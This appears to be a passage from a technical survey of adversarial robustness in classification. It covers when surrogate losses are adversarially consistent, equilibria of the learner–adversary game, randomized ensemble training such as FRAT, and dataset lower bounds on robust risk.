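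Consistency is the corresponding property for a whole data distribution. A loss is consistent if, whenever the surrogate risk of a sequence of score functions tends to its minimum, the error rate does too. Without an adversary, a learner who may use any score function can choose the score separately at each point, so calibration and consistency coincide. A convex loss has both properties exactly when its derivative at 0 exists and is negative, as it is for the hinge and exponential losses.

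Adversarial consistency is the same requirement, with the adversarial surrogate risk and the adversarial risk replacing the standard ones. The score at one point now affects the loss at every input within ε of it, so testing a loss one point at a time no longer determines whether it is consistent.

### An equilibrium for the surrogate game

The surrogate defines a zero-sum game of its own, in which the learner picks a score function and the adversary picks an attacked distribution $Q$ by moving inputs at most ε. Let $\eta_Q(x)$ be the probability that a point found at $x$ after the attack is positive. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that

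$$\inf_f R^\phi_\varepsilon(f)=\max_Q\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[C^*_\phi(\eta_Q(x))\big].$$

The duality gap is therefore zero. Some attack attains the right-hand side, and some score function attains the left-hand side if scores may be infinite. With the exponential loss, for example, the optimal score is infinite at points whose label is certain to be positive. The theorem holds for any data distribution in Euclidean space, with or without a density, and φ need not be convex.

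Frank and Niles-Weed use the Fenchel–Rockafellar theorem, which equates the minimum of a convex problem with the maximum of a concave one. The adversarial surrogate risk is not convex in $f$ unless φ is convex, so they replace $\phi(f)$ and $\phi(-f)$ with two separate functions $h_+$ and $h_-$, which only have to satisfy $\eta h_++(1-\eta)h_-\ge C^*_\phi(\eta)$ for every η at every point. This relaxed problem is convex. They show that one of its solutions comes from an actual score function, so the relaxation does not lower the minimum.

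Complementary slackness identifies the optimal strategies. A score function $f^*$ and an attack $Q^*$ are both optimal exactly when they meet two conditions:

1. No permitted attack causes $f^*$ a larger surrogate loss than $Q^*$ does.
2. At almost every point of the attacked distribution, the score $f^*(x)$ minimizes the conditional risk for $\eta_{Q^*}(x)$.

These are the surrogate versions of the two conditions that characterize an equilibrium under the 0-1 loss, and they show why one attack can be optimal for many losses. For the exponential loss, the best score at a point is $\tfrac12\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, which is strictly increasing in η. By the first condition, an optimal attack must therefore move each positive input to the reachable point where η is lowest, and each negative input to the reachable point where η is highest.

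For another loss, we can use the smallest score that minimizes its conditional risk at each point. This score never falls as η rises, so the same moves are still the most damaging and the first condition holds. The second condition holds by construction. The technical step is defining η at points that no attacked input reaches, which is necessary because the adversary could have moved inputs there. Frank and Niles-Weed construct such an extension from the exponential loss and prove that it gives an optimal score function for every loss they consider.

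In the Gaussian example with means −1 and 1 and ε = 0.5, the attack shifts both classes inward, which gives $\eta(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The table includes the ρ-margin loss, $\min(1,\max(0,1-\alpha/\rho))$, which falls from 1 to 0 as the margin α rises from 0 to ρ.

| Loss | An optimal score | Lowest surrogate risk | Adversarial risk of that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $x/2$ | 0.882 | 0.309 |
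| Hinge | 1 above 0, −1 below | 0.617 | 0.309 |
| ρ-margin | ρ above 0, −ρ below | 0.309 | 0.309 |

All three scores change sign at 0, the most robust threshold, and the inward shift is optimal against each of them. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest this might explain why attacks transfer between trained networks, since the worst attack depends on the data and not on which optimal score function the learner found. Real networks are at best near-optimal, so the theorem makes this explanation plausible but does not prove it.

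### How a convex loss can fail

Some score function minimizes the surrogate loss, but training only produces a sequence of functions whose surrogate loss approaches that minimum. Such a sequence can fail to approach the optimal adversarial risk even when a function that minimizes the surrogate loss achieves it.

Suppose the classes are equally likely and both are uniform on a ball of radius ε. Every point is as likely to be positive as negative, so no classifier has a risk below 1/2, and answering "negative" everywhere attains it. Let φ be convex. By convexity,

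$$\tfrac12\big[\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)\big]\ge\phi(0),$$

so no score function has a surrogate risk below $\phi(0)$, and the score that is 0 everywhere attains this value.

Now let the score be $1/n$ everywhere except at the centre of the ball, where it is $-1/n$. Every positive input can reach the centre, and every negative input can reach a point other than the centre, so all inputs can be misclassified and the adversarial risk is 1 for every $n$. Yet the worst margin at every input is $-1/n$, so the surrogate risk is $\phi(-1/n)$, which tends to the minimum as $n$ grows. With the hinge loss, the surrogate risk is $1+1/n$ and the minimum is 1.

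An ordinary linear score also fails here, so the failure does not depend on the isolated point. Let $f_n(x)=x_1/n$, where $x_1$ is the first coordinate. Every input lies within ε of the plane $x_1=0$, so the adversary can push almost every input across it, and the adversarial risk is again 1. As $n$ grows, the scores shrink towards zero and the surrogate risk tends to $\phi(0)$. The surrogate barely penalizes a wrong label when the score is close to zero.

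### Which losses always work?

In their paper on consistency, Frank and Niles-Weed prove that this is the only way for a loss to fail. A continuous loss of the kind described above is adversarially consistent for every distribution if and only if

$$C^*_\phi(1/2)<\phi(0).$$

With an adversary, a score of 0 must be worse than some other choice also at points where the labels are equally likely (η = 1/2). Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, gives a matching criterion for learning without an adversary, which requires $C^*_\phi(\eta)<\phi(0)$ only for η different from 1/2.

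By the inequality above, no convex loss passes the test. For example, the hinge loss has a conditional risk of exactly 1 at a tie for every score between −1 and 1, including 0. The ρ-margin loss passes because a score of ρ gives $\tfrac12(0+1)=\tfrac12$, while a score of 0 gives 1. With this loss, scores of $\pm1/n$ in the ball example have a surrogate risk of 1, and a constant score of ρ has a surrogate risk of 1/2, so the bad sequence is no longer a minimizing sequence.

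A non-convex loss is not necessarily adversarially consistent. The sigmoid loss $\phi(\alpha)=1/(1+e^{\alpha})$ is not convex, but $\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)=1$ for every α, so a score of 0 is as good as any other when the two classes are equally likely. Shifting the loss to $1/(1+e^{\alpha-\tau})$ with τ > 0 makes a score of 0 suboptimal in this case. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues proved in 2022 that no convex loss is adversarially consistent. They also conjectured that a class of shifted losses, including this one, is consistent, and the criterion confirms it.

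The criterion suffices because of the two slackness conditions, which any minimizing sequence must satisfy in the limit. Under the second condition, the conditional risk of the scores approaches its minimum on the attacked distribution. If $C^*_\phi(1/2)<\phi(0)$, scores near zero have a conditional risk above this minimum by at least a fixed amount, so fewer and fewer attacked points have such scores. The first condition means that no other attack can raise the surrogate loss appreciably. Flipping the predicted label of a point whose score is well away from zero would raise it appreciably, so the adversary can cause almost no extra errors.

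For the ρ-margin loss there is a shorter argument. This loss is never below the 0-1 loss, and the lowest risks for the two are equal because $C^*_\phi(\eta)=\min(\eta,1-\eta)$. Subtracting the common minimum, which we write as $R^*_\varepsilon$, gives

$$R_\varepsilon(f)-R^*_\varepsilon\;\le\;R^\phi_\varepsilon(f)-R^*_\varepsilon .$$

A score function within 0.01 of the lowest surrogate risk is within 0.01 of the lowest adversarial risk. But the loss is flat for all negative margins, so an input that the adversary can push well past the boundary provides no gradient. Consistency guarantees a good classifier if training reaches the minimum, but a non-convex loss can make the minimum harder to reach.

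### When a convex loss is good enough

*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* characterizes when a surrogate loss is adversarially consistent for a given data distribution with a density. The result applies to any loss, convex or not, that is consistent without an adversary and satisfies $C^*_\phi(1/2)=\phi(0)$. Such a loss is adversarially consistent exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy, which means that some worst-case attack creates ties between the classes with probability zero.

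If ties have probability zero, nearly all attacked points have a clear majority label, and scores that minimize the surrogate risk cannot stay near zero at those points. If the optimal classifier is not unique, two optimal positive regions have a suboptimal one between them. The learner can classify according to this suboptimal region, with scores of $\pm1/n$ at the tied points, and the surrogate risk still tends to its minimum as $n$ grows.

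For the two Gaussians with means −1 and 1, the optimum is unique when ε < 1, so the hinge loss is consistent. At ε = 1, the adversary can make the classes identical. As $n$ grows, the surrogate risk of a score equal to $1/n$ at the point 1 and $-1/n$ elsewhere then approaches the minimum, but its adversarial risk is 0.58, above the optimum of 0.50. If the Gaussians share a mean but have different variances, the optimum is unique for every ε, so a standard convex loss is always consistent.

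The evenly spread data with a jump at 0, where the probability of a positive label rises from 1/4 to 3/4, are the opposite case. At ε = 0.2, every threshold between −0.2 and 0.2 is optimal, with an adversarial risk of 0.40. Consider this score:

| Interval | Score |
|---|---|
| −1 to −0.2 | −1 |
| −0.2 to 0 | $1/n$ |
| 0 to 0.2 | $-1/n$ |
| 0.2 to 1 | 1 |

The two middle labels are reversed. As $n$ grows, the hinge risk tends to 0.80, its lowest possible value, but the adversarial risk is 0.55 for every $n$. The same construction works for any positive budget up to 1/3.

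The result in the other direction does not always require a density. If the lowest adversarial risk is zero, as when the classes are well separated, no attack can create a tie, so every loss that is consistent without an adversary is also consistent with one.

### Moving the threshold after training

In the example with the jump, the score function is nearly ideal, and the excess adversarial risk comes from thresholding it at 0. If the learner instead labels points positive when the score exceeds 0.5, the boundary moves to 0.2 and the adversarial risk falls from 0.55 to the optimal 0.40. A threshold of −0.5 also achieves the optimal risk.

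For the hinge loss, the threshold argument for randomized classifiers explains why such a cut always exists. Clip all scores to the range from −1 to 1, which never increases the hinge loss, and consider a randomized classifier that answers "positive" with probability $(1+f(x))/2$. The hinge loss $1-yf(x)$ is then exactly twice its probability of error. The adversarial hinge risk is therefore twice the adversarial risk of this randomized classifier, which equals the average adversarial risk over all possible cuts. At least one cut $s$ satisfies

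$$R_\varepsilon(\{f>s\})-R^*_\varepsilon\;\le\;\tfrac12\Big(R^\phi_\varepsilon(f)-\inf_g R^\phi_\varepsilon(g)\Big).$$

This holds for every distribution, even when the hinge loss is inconsistent at the usual cut. In the ball example, the only bad cuts are those between $-1/n$ and $1/n$, which include 0. Frank reports that Li and Telgarsky (2023) proved a bound for convex losses in which the learner may choose the cut. To choose it well, the learner must estimate the adversarial risk at several cuts, but this is a search over one number, done after training.

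### How fast does the adversarial risk fall?

Consistency describes only what happens in the limit, as the surrogate risk approaches its minimum. Frank asks how much adversarial risk can remain when the surrogate risk is close to that minimum, with the classification threshold fixed at 0.

The question is easiest when the lowest possible adversarial risk is zero. Any input that the adversary can cause to be misclassified has a worst-case surrogate loss of at least $\phi(0)$, so the adversarial risk is at most the surrogate risk divided by $\phi(0)$. For the hinge and exponential losses, $\phi(0)=1$.

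A second bound assumes that some optimal attack in the surrogate game leaves every point with a clear majority label, so that η differs from 1/2 by at least $a$. This is Massart's noise condition, applied to the attacked data. If $C^*_\phi(1/2-a)<\phi(0)$, then

$$R_\varepsilon(f)-R^*_\varepsilon\;\le\;\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{R^\phi_\varepsilon(f)-\inf_g R^\phi_\varepsilon(g)}{\phi(0)-C^*_\phi(1/2-a)} .$$

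For a loss that passes the consistency criterion, $a$ can be 0, and the bound holds for every distribution.

The constant, about 2.62, comes from balancing two cases that arise when the optimal attack leaves an input correctly labelled although another move would fool the classifier. If the score at the attacked point is high, the other move raises the surrogate loss considerably. If the score is close to zero, it is far from the best score for that point, which also raises the surrogate risk. Frank chooses the dividing line between high and low scores so that both cases give the same constant. The constant is probably larger than necessary, since for the ρ-margin loss the formula multiplies the excess surrogate risk by 5.24, while the direct argument gives a factor of 1.

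One of Frank's examples has the same label probabilities as the data with a jump at 0, but its two halves are at least 2ε apart. The adversary can't usefully mix them, so an optimal attack leaves the data unchanged and $a=1/4$. The factor in the bound is then 5.24 for the hinge loss and 19.5 for the exponential loss. When the halves touch, the original labels are just as noisy, but the attack creates ties and no such bound exists. It is an open question which conditions on the original data prevent this.

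Frank's third bound covers a convex loss when the optimum is unique but η can come arbitrarily close to 1/2 after the attack. The bound depends on how much attacked data has η near 1/2, and it can be very weak. For equally likely Gaussians with means −0.5 and 0.5, standard deviation 1 and ε = 0.25, Frank's estimates imply that a hinge risk within one millionth of its minimum guarantees only that the adversarial risk is within about 0.11 of the optimum. Frank attributes part of the bound's constant to the method of proof and leaves open how far the bounds can be improved.

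### Restricted classes of score functions

All these results let the learner use any measurable score function. Research on narrower classes began with calibration. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) studied linear classifiers, for which the adversary's effect is easy to write down. If the weight vector has length 1 and the budget is in straight-line distance, an attack lowers the margin by exactly ε. At a point with score α and equally likely labels, the conditional surrogate risk is

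$$\tfrac12\big[\phi(\alpha-\varepsilon)+\phi(-\alpha-\varepsilon)\big].$$

If φ is convex, α = 0 minimizes this expression, which puts the input on the boundary. An input there is vulnerable whatever its label, so its error under attack is 1, while any point farther than ε from the boundary has an error of 1/2. So no convex loss is calibrated for this class. The ρ-margin loss is calibrated because its minimizers at a tie lie at least ρ + ε from the boundary.

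Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) showed that calibration within a class still does not guarantee consistency. For example, suppose negative inputs are at 0 and positive inputs at 0.4, equally likely, with ε = 0.1. Let the learner use only scores of the form $x-t$, and let the loss be the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1. The threshold $t=0.2$ makes no errors under attack, but its worst-case margins are only 0.1, so its surrogate risk is 0.9. The threshold $t=-1$ labels both groups positive and has a surrogate risk of 1/2, the lowest in the class. Training would therefore choose $t=-1$ over $t=0.2$, even though its adversarial risk is 1/2 rather than 0.

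The loss is calibrated at each input separately, since we can choose a threshold that gives any desired score there. But both inputs share one threshold, and the score has a fixed scale. If ρ is 0.1 instead of 1, the threshold at 0.2 has zero surrogate risk and the problem disappears. Frank and Niles-Weed note that Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) proved positive results for a variant of the ρ-margin loss in typical function classes. It is still an open question whether Frank's bounds can strengthen such results.

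### More than two classes and a game that is not zero-sum

In 2024, *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* listed consistency with more than two classes as an open problem. The two-class proof does not carry over directly because it relies on a zero duality gap for deterministic classifiers, and with more than two classes the gap can be positive even for three points in a triangle.

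With more than two classes, the attack that most increases the surrogate loss may also fail to cause an error when another attack would succeed. With two classes, an attack that maximizes a strictly decreasing surrogate loss also minimizes the margin, so it causes an error whenever any attack can. With three classes, suppose the adversary can move an input of class 1 to either of two points, and the network uses the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true class.

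| Destination | Probabilities for classes 1, 2 and 3 | Cross-entropy | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36, 0.32, 0.32 | 1.02 | 1 (correct) |
| B | 0.45, 0.55, 0 | 0.80 | 2 (wrong) |

An adversary who maximizes the cross-entropy moves the input to A and fails, although B would have succeeded.

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the usual surrogate relaxation voids all guarantees on the trained classifier's robustness. They propose giving the players different objectives. The adversary tries to cause misclassification by making some wrong class score higher than the true class, and the learner minimizes a surrogate loss on the resulting inputs. One player's gain is then no longer the other's loss, so the minimax theorems for the surrogate game do not apply.

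Training on a surrogate loss still gives some guarantee if the adversary maximizes the surrogate exactly. A classifier assigns the true class of a misclassified input a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy on that input is at least 0.693. The adversarial risk therefore cannot exceed the adversarial cross-entropy risk divided by 0.693. This bound is uninformative once the average loss exceeds 0.693, and it fails if the attack used in training finds only part of the possible loss.

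Robey and colleagues' algorithm, BETA, attacks each input once for every wrong class and keeps the perturbation that puts a wrong class furthest ahead of the correct one. Robey's dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, tests BETA as an attack on CIFAR-10 networks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. BETA ran for 30 steps from one starting point, while AutoAttack combined four attacks with 100 steps and five restarts. Robey and colleagues report that BETA matches leading attacks and sometimes outperforms them.

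As a training method, it reaches about the same robustness as standard adversarial training, but it reportedly avoids robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on new data falls late in training while accuracy on the training data keeps rising.

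## How can the value of the game and a near-equilibrium be computed from data?

The adversarial risk of any mixture of classifiers is an upper bound on the value of the game, because the learner can always play that mixture. For any attack fixed in advance, the error of the best classifier against it is a lower bound. If the two bounds differ by δ, the mixture and the attack form a δ-approximate equilibrium. Some algorithms search for mixtures with low adversarial risk, and others search for attacks against which every classifier has high error.

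### Choosing weights for fixed classifiers

Meunier and colleagues give two algorithms for a learner who already has $L$ classifiers and only has to choose their weights $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_L$. On $N$ data points, the adversarial risk of the mixture is

$$\widehat R(\lambda)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \sup_{d(x_i,x')\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{k=1}^L\lambda_k\,\ell\big(\theta_k,(x',y_i)\big).$$

The risk is linear in the weights for any fixed attack, so $\widehat R$ is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. The first algorithm repeats three steps.

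1. An attack oracle finds the most damaging perturbation of each input against the current mixture.
2. The learner computes the average loss $g_k$ of each classifier on the perturbed inputs.
3. The learner subtracts $\eta g_k$ from each weight $\lambda_k$, where η is the step size, and then takes the nearest list of non-negative weights that add up to 1.

In the three-point example with only $f_1$ and $f_2$, suppose the weights start at 0.7 and 0.3 and η is 0.2. The adversary sends the negative inputs to −1, where $f_1$ errs, so the losses are 1 and 1/2. The new weights are 0.65 and 0.35. After four steps both weights are 0.5, and they then oscillate around that value.

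The guarantee is therefore for the best weights found in $T$ steps, not for the last ones. If the loss is at most $M$ and $\eta=2/(M\sqrt{LT})$, then

$$\min_{t\le T}\widehat R(\lambda_t)-\min_\lambda\widehat R(\lambda)\;\le\;2\delta+2M\sqrt{\frac LT},$$

where δ limits how far any classifier's loss under the oracle's attack may be from its loss under a truly optimal one. With ten classifiers, the 0-1 loss and a perfect oracle, the formula requires 400,000 steps to come within 0.01 of the optimum. Each step also requires an attack on every data point, and Meunier and colleagues note that finding the worst perturbation is usually NP-hard.

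The average of all the attacks in the same run gives a strategy for the adversary. By a standard argument from online learning, this strategy is nearly optimal if the oracle is accurate. In the example, the attacks alternate between −1 and +1 once the weights have settled, so their average approaches the even split that the adversary uses at equilibrium.

The second algorithm does not need an oracle. It penalizes the adversary for concentrating on a few perturbations, which replaces the maximum at each input by a smooth approximation. The learner draws $m$ random points $u_{i1},\dots,u_{im}$ within ε of each input, keeps the input's label, and minimizes

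$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\alpha\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\exp\Big(\frac1\alpha\sum_{k=1}^L\lambda_k\,\ell(\theta_k,u_{ij})\Big)\Big).$$

As α approaches 0, each term approaches the largest loss among the sampled points. The function is smooth and convex, so with an accelerated gradient method the error after $T$ iterations shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$.

Smoothing and sampling each introduce an error. If at least a share $C$ of the permitted perturbations at every input produce a loss within β of the worst one, smoothing changes the optimal risk by at most $2\alpha|\log C|+\beta$. Sampling adds an error of order $Me^{M/\alpha}\sqrt{\log L/m}$. A smaller α reduces the smoothing error but increases the sampling error.

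The two requirements are incompatible for images. Suppose an attack on a CIFAR-10 image succeeds only if each of the 3,072 pixel values lies in one particular half of its permitted range. Then $C=2^{-3072}$, and keeping $2\alpha|\log C|$ below 0.1 requires an α of about 0.00002. With $M=1$, the factor $e^{M/\alpha}$ in the sampling error exceeds $e^{40{,}000}$.

### Training the networks as well

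Both guarantees apply to a fixed list of classifiers, but a learner who uses neural networks also wants to train them. Meunier and colleagues do this with a heuristic that has no guarantee. It attacks the current mixture, updates one randomly chosen network on the resulting images, and occasionally updates the mixture's weights.

Meunier and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with one to four ResNet-18 networks and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The mixtures were more than one percentage point more accurate under attack than a single adversarially trained network. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Each result is the better of two runs, and they say the amount of computation required made it hard to draw precise conclusions.

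*Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* proposes Fully Randomized Adversarial Training (FRAT), an algorithm that updates both players' distributions. The learner updates each network with a gradient step to reduce its loss on the current adversarial examples. It also multiplies each network's weight by $\exp(-\eta'\times\text{loss})$ and rescales the weights to sum to 1, which shifts weight towards networks with lower losses.

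The adversary draws a perturbed version of each input from a distribution over the ε-ball. The density at a point is proportional to $\exp(\text{expected loss}/\beta)$, so points with higher expected loss are more likely. This loss is computed for the average of all the learner's mixtures so far. In practice, the algorithm approximates the draw by projected gradient descent with a little Gaussian noise in each step. The adversary's final strategy is the average of its draws over time.

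The convergence theorem applies to an idealized version in which time is continuous and the learner has a distribution over the whole parameter space rather than over a few networks. After time $T$, the averaged strategies are within about $1/T$ of an equilibrium, up to a logarithmic factor. The theorem also assumes a smooth, bounded loss, so it does not cover the 0-1 loss.

To get this rate, the networks' parameters must move at a speed that shrinks like $1/T^2$. Each network then moves a distance of order $1/T$ over the whole run, so training hardly changes it. The idealized learner converges by shifting weight among the networks it started with, which works because its initial distribution covers the entire parameter space. A learner with two to four networks cannot cover that space, so it depends on the gradient steps, which the theorem treats as a source of error.

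The experiments use the same kind of network, budget and attack as those of Meunier and colleagues. The table gives percent accuracy, and accuracy under attack is measured against a combination of two strong versions of projected gradient descent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, one network | 80.6 | 47.6 | 54.1 | 23.2 |
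| Boosted Adversarial Training, two networks | 80.6 | 45.0 | 52.5 | 22.5 |
| Meunier and colleagues' heuristic, four networks | 79.2 | 47.3 | 54.2 | 24.2 |
| FRAT, two networks | 81.1 | 48.5 | 54.6 | 23.9 |
| FRAT, four networks | 81.6 | 49.4 | 55.6 | 25.5 |

FRAT with four networks gains about two percentage points over a single network, but each training step on CIFAR-10 takes 3.19 seconds instead of 0.72. In this comparison, the earlier heuristic does no better than one network on CIFAR-10. Boosted Adversarial Training does worse than one network on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy is 53.3% against an attack that maximizes the cross-entropy, the loss used to train it, but 45.2% against an attack that uses a different loss.

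These accuracies don't show how close any mixture is to an equilibrium. Four FRAT networks err on 50.6% of CIFAR-10 images under attack, but without a lower bound on the game's value, nobody can tell whether much improvement is possible. A stronger attack could also raise their risk.

### Lower bounds that hold for every classifier

For two equally likely classes and a finite dataset, the lowest risk any classifier can have can be computed by matching as many inputs as possible with inputs of the other class at most 2ε away. In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues computed this bound on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ budgets, and compared it with the risk of the best robustly trained networks of the time. The gap between the networks' risk and the bound grew with the budget and was especially large on CIFAR-10.

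They also use the bound to judge whether a budget is reasonable. If the bound is 0, nothing in the data rules out a perfectly robust classifier. If it is close to 1/2, no training method can help.

With more classes, the exact optimum is the value of a linear program, the fractional packing problem on the conflict hypergraph. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*. The program can be enormous. The CIFAR-10 training set has 5,000 images in each of ten classes, so about $10^{37}$ sets of images might form a hyperedge.

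They address this by keeping only hyperedges with at most $m$ members. Even with pairs alone, about 1.1 billion candidates remain. Dropping constraints can only raise the learner's best accuracy, so the result is still a lower bound on risk. This bound is the exact value of a game that is easier for the learner, in which the adversary must also give the learner a list of $m$ labels that includes the true one.

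A program that considers only pairs or triples of inputs can underestimate the optimal error, and the size of the gap depends on how many classes the adversary can bring together. If the adversary can move ten equally likely inputs from different classes to one point, the optimal error is 0.9, but the program gives 0.5 with pairs and 0.67 with triples.

Dai and colleagues therefore also compute an upper bound on the optimal risk, by generalizing a result of Caro and Wei about graphs. The idea is to put the inputs in random order and protect every input that comes before all those it conflicts with. An input with $d$ conflicts is protected with probability $1/(1+d)$, so some classifier has an accuracy of at least the average of these probabilities.

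On benchmark datasets, the two bounds nearly coincided for commonly used budgets, so the truncated program was close to exact there. Combining the optimal risks of all two-class problems instead gave a very loose bound. Dai and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks were much farther from the optimum with many classes than in the earlier two-class comparisons.

The dual of the linear program gives the adversary's strategy, which groups inputs and moves each group to a common point. If an optimal grouping covers an input with more mass than its probability, every optimal classifier has zero probability of classifying that input correctly under the worst attack. In the triangle with one input per class, this happens to the two less likely inputs when the third has probability above 1/2.

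García Trillos and colleagues point out that most optimal transport algorithms solve a problem and its dual together. Running such an algorithm once on their multimarginal formulation can therefore produce both the robust classifier and the attack.

These bounds are for the 0-1 loss, while training usually minimizes another loss such as the cross-entropy. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* extends the transport approach to such losses. For finite data, Dai and colleagues note that the same constraints work, with a different objective, for any loss that falls as the probability of the correct label rises. Suppose two inputs of different classes have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the adversary can make them identical. Under the 0-1 loss, the learner always chooses the more probable input's label and has a risk of 0.1. Under the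 cross-entropy, it gives the labels probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, which achieves the lowest possible loss of 0.325.

### Why a finite sample makes the game look easier

All these dataset bounds apply only to the sampled points. For example, suppose the labels are fair coin tosses unrelated to the inputs. No classifier can have a true risk below 1/2, but if the sampled inputs are all more than 2ε apart, some classifier makes no errors on them under attack, so the computed bound is 0.

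For a fixed classifier, the adversarial risk on a sample equals the true adversarial risk on average. But the lowest risk on each sample comes from a classifier chosen for that sample, so on average it is at most the lowest true risk. A bound computed from a dataset therefore tends to be too optimistic. If trained networks have a much higher risk than the bound, the training may fall short, the bound may be too low, or both.

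In 2019, Pydi and Jog placed a Gaussian at every data point and bounded the risk for the resulting mixture. A classifier can separate two points of opposite classes at distance 3ε even after the adversary moves each by up to ε. If each point becomes a Gaussian with standard deviation ε, the adversary can shift their centres to within ε of each other, and every classifier then errs at least 30.9% of the time. The result depends on the standard deviation, which the data don't determine.

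### Inference about the true value

*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, from September 2026, derives the distribution of this sampling error for a version of the game in which the adversary pays for each move. Let $V_n$ be the value of the game on $n$ independent data points. The first of its two central limit theorems is

$$\sqrt n\,\big(V_n-\mathbb E[V_n]\big)\;\to\;\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad \sigma^2=\operatorname{Var}\big(g(x,y)\big).$$

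Here $g$ is the optimal potential, which solves the dual transport problem. At a labelled input, $g$ equals the probability of a correct answer after the adversary's best move from that input, plus the cost of that move. The variance is the same as if the learner had fixed the optimal classifier before seeing the sample.

Since $g$ lies between 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2. With 10,000 data points, $V_n$ is then within about one percentage point of its mean in roughly 95% of samples. But that mean, the average of $V_n$ over samples of this size, can be well below the true value, so $V_n$ plus or minus one percentage point is not a 95% confidence interval for the true value.

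The second theorem removes the bias by adding random noise, such as Gaussian noise, to the inputs in both the sample and the true distribution. The value on the noisy sample is then approximately normal around the true value of the noisy game, again with an error of order $1/\sqrt n$. This gives a confidence interval, but only for the value of the noisy game.

Both theorems require the following:

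- **A regular attack cost.** The cost must be a continuous, strictly convex function of the displacement that grows faster than the distance itself. An example is $(d/\varepsilon)^p$ with $p>1$ and straight-line distance.
- **A unique optimal potential.** The paper proves uniqueness for two classes if each has a density and a connected support, and if the optimal attack leaves some inputs unpaired. For more classes it is an assumption.

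The second theorem also needs a sufficiently smooth noise density and data without heavy tails.

The usual perturbation budget fails the first condition because its cost is not continuous. In the paper's example, ε = 1, distance is the sum of the changes in each coordinate, and three equally likely inputs, each from a different class, are at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The adversary can move all three to the origin, so the lowest risk is 2/3. If the third input is even slightly further left, the adversary can no longer move it to the same point as either of the others, and the lowest risk drops to 1/3. A tiny error in the data can therefore halve the value of the game. With a large $p$, the cost $(d/\varepsilon)^p$ approximates the budget, but its slope at distance ε is $p/\varepsilon$, so the cost becomes less regular as the approximation improves.

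Under the same condition on the cost, equilibria computed from growing samples have a subsequence that converges to an equilibrium for the true distribution. Convergence can be very slow. For data in $d\ge3$ dimensions with a finite third moment, the excess risk of the sample's best classifier shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/d}$. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with $d=3072$, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.996. The rate improves if the data lie near a lower-dimensional set, but with an effective dimension of 20 the factor is still 0.58.

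### Games built from existing models

An equilibrium is much easier to compute if each player has only a few options. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) studies a game with two options for each player. The defender deploys either an ordinary model or a defended one, which is trained to resist attacks. The attacker cannot query the deployed model in advance, so it crafts perturbations on its own model, which may also be ordinary or defended, and hopes they transfer to the deployed one.

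The payoffs are average error rates measured on 78 publicly available target models for CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and 85 for ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255. The table gives the error percentages for one attack, a gradient method called VNI-FGSM.

| Attacker's model | CIFAR-10, ordinary target | CIFAR-10, defended target | ImageNet, ordinary target | ImageNet, defended target |
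|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.55 | 15.68 | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 29.82 | 29.47 | 34.84 | 36.41 |

On CIFAR-10, the game has a pure equilibrium in which both players use defended models, and the error is 29.47%. This equilibrium holds by a small margin, since a defender facing an attacker with a defended model would lose only 0.35 percentage points by switching. The equilibrium is mixed for five of the other eight attacks.

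The comparison reverses on ImageNet, where defended models make more errors than ordinary ones both on unperturbed images (28.34% against 24.22%) and when the attacker uses a defended model. Whichever models the two players choose, one of them gains by switching, as in matching pennies. At the mixed equilibrium, the defender deploys an ordinary model with probability 21.5%, the attacker uses one with probability 5.3%, and the error is 36.07%. Randomizing lowers the error by 0.34 percentage points compared with always deploying a defended model.

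If the attacker can also choose among all nine attacks, the equilibrium remains pure on CIFAR-10 and mixed on ImageNet, where the saving falls to 0.18 points. Fenaux and colleagues call such savings the cost of transparency, because a defender loses them by revealing which kind of model it uses. Their transparent game requires the defender to commit to one kind of model. If the defender instead announced only the probabilities and kept the draw secret, it would lose nothing, because the order of play does not matter when both players can randomize.

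This game can have a mixed equilibrium with any number of classes, and it gives no information about the randomization gap for a learner who can choose any classifier. The defender can only choose between two groups of existing models, and the attacker never optimizes a perturbation against the deployed model. An adversary who knew the models and their weights could fool an ordinary model on almost every image. Against that adversary, mixing an ordinary model with a defended one could lower the risk only if the defended model alone failed on more than half of inputs.
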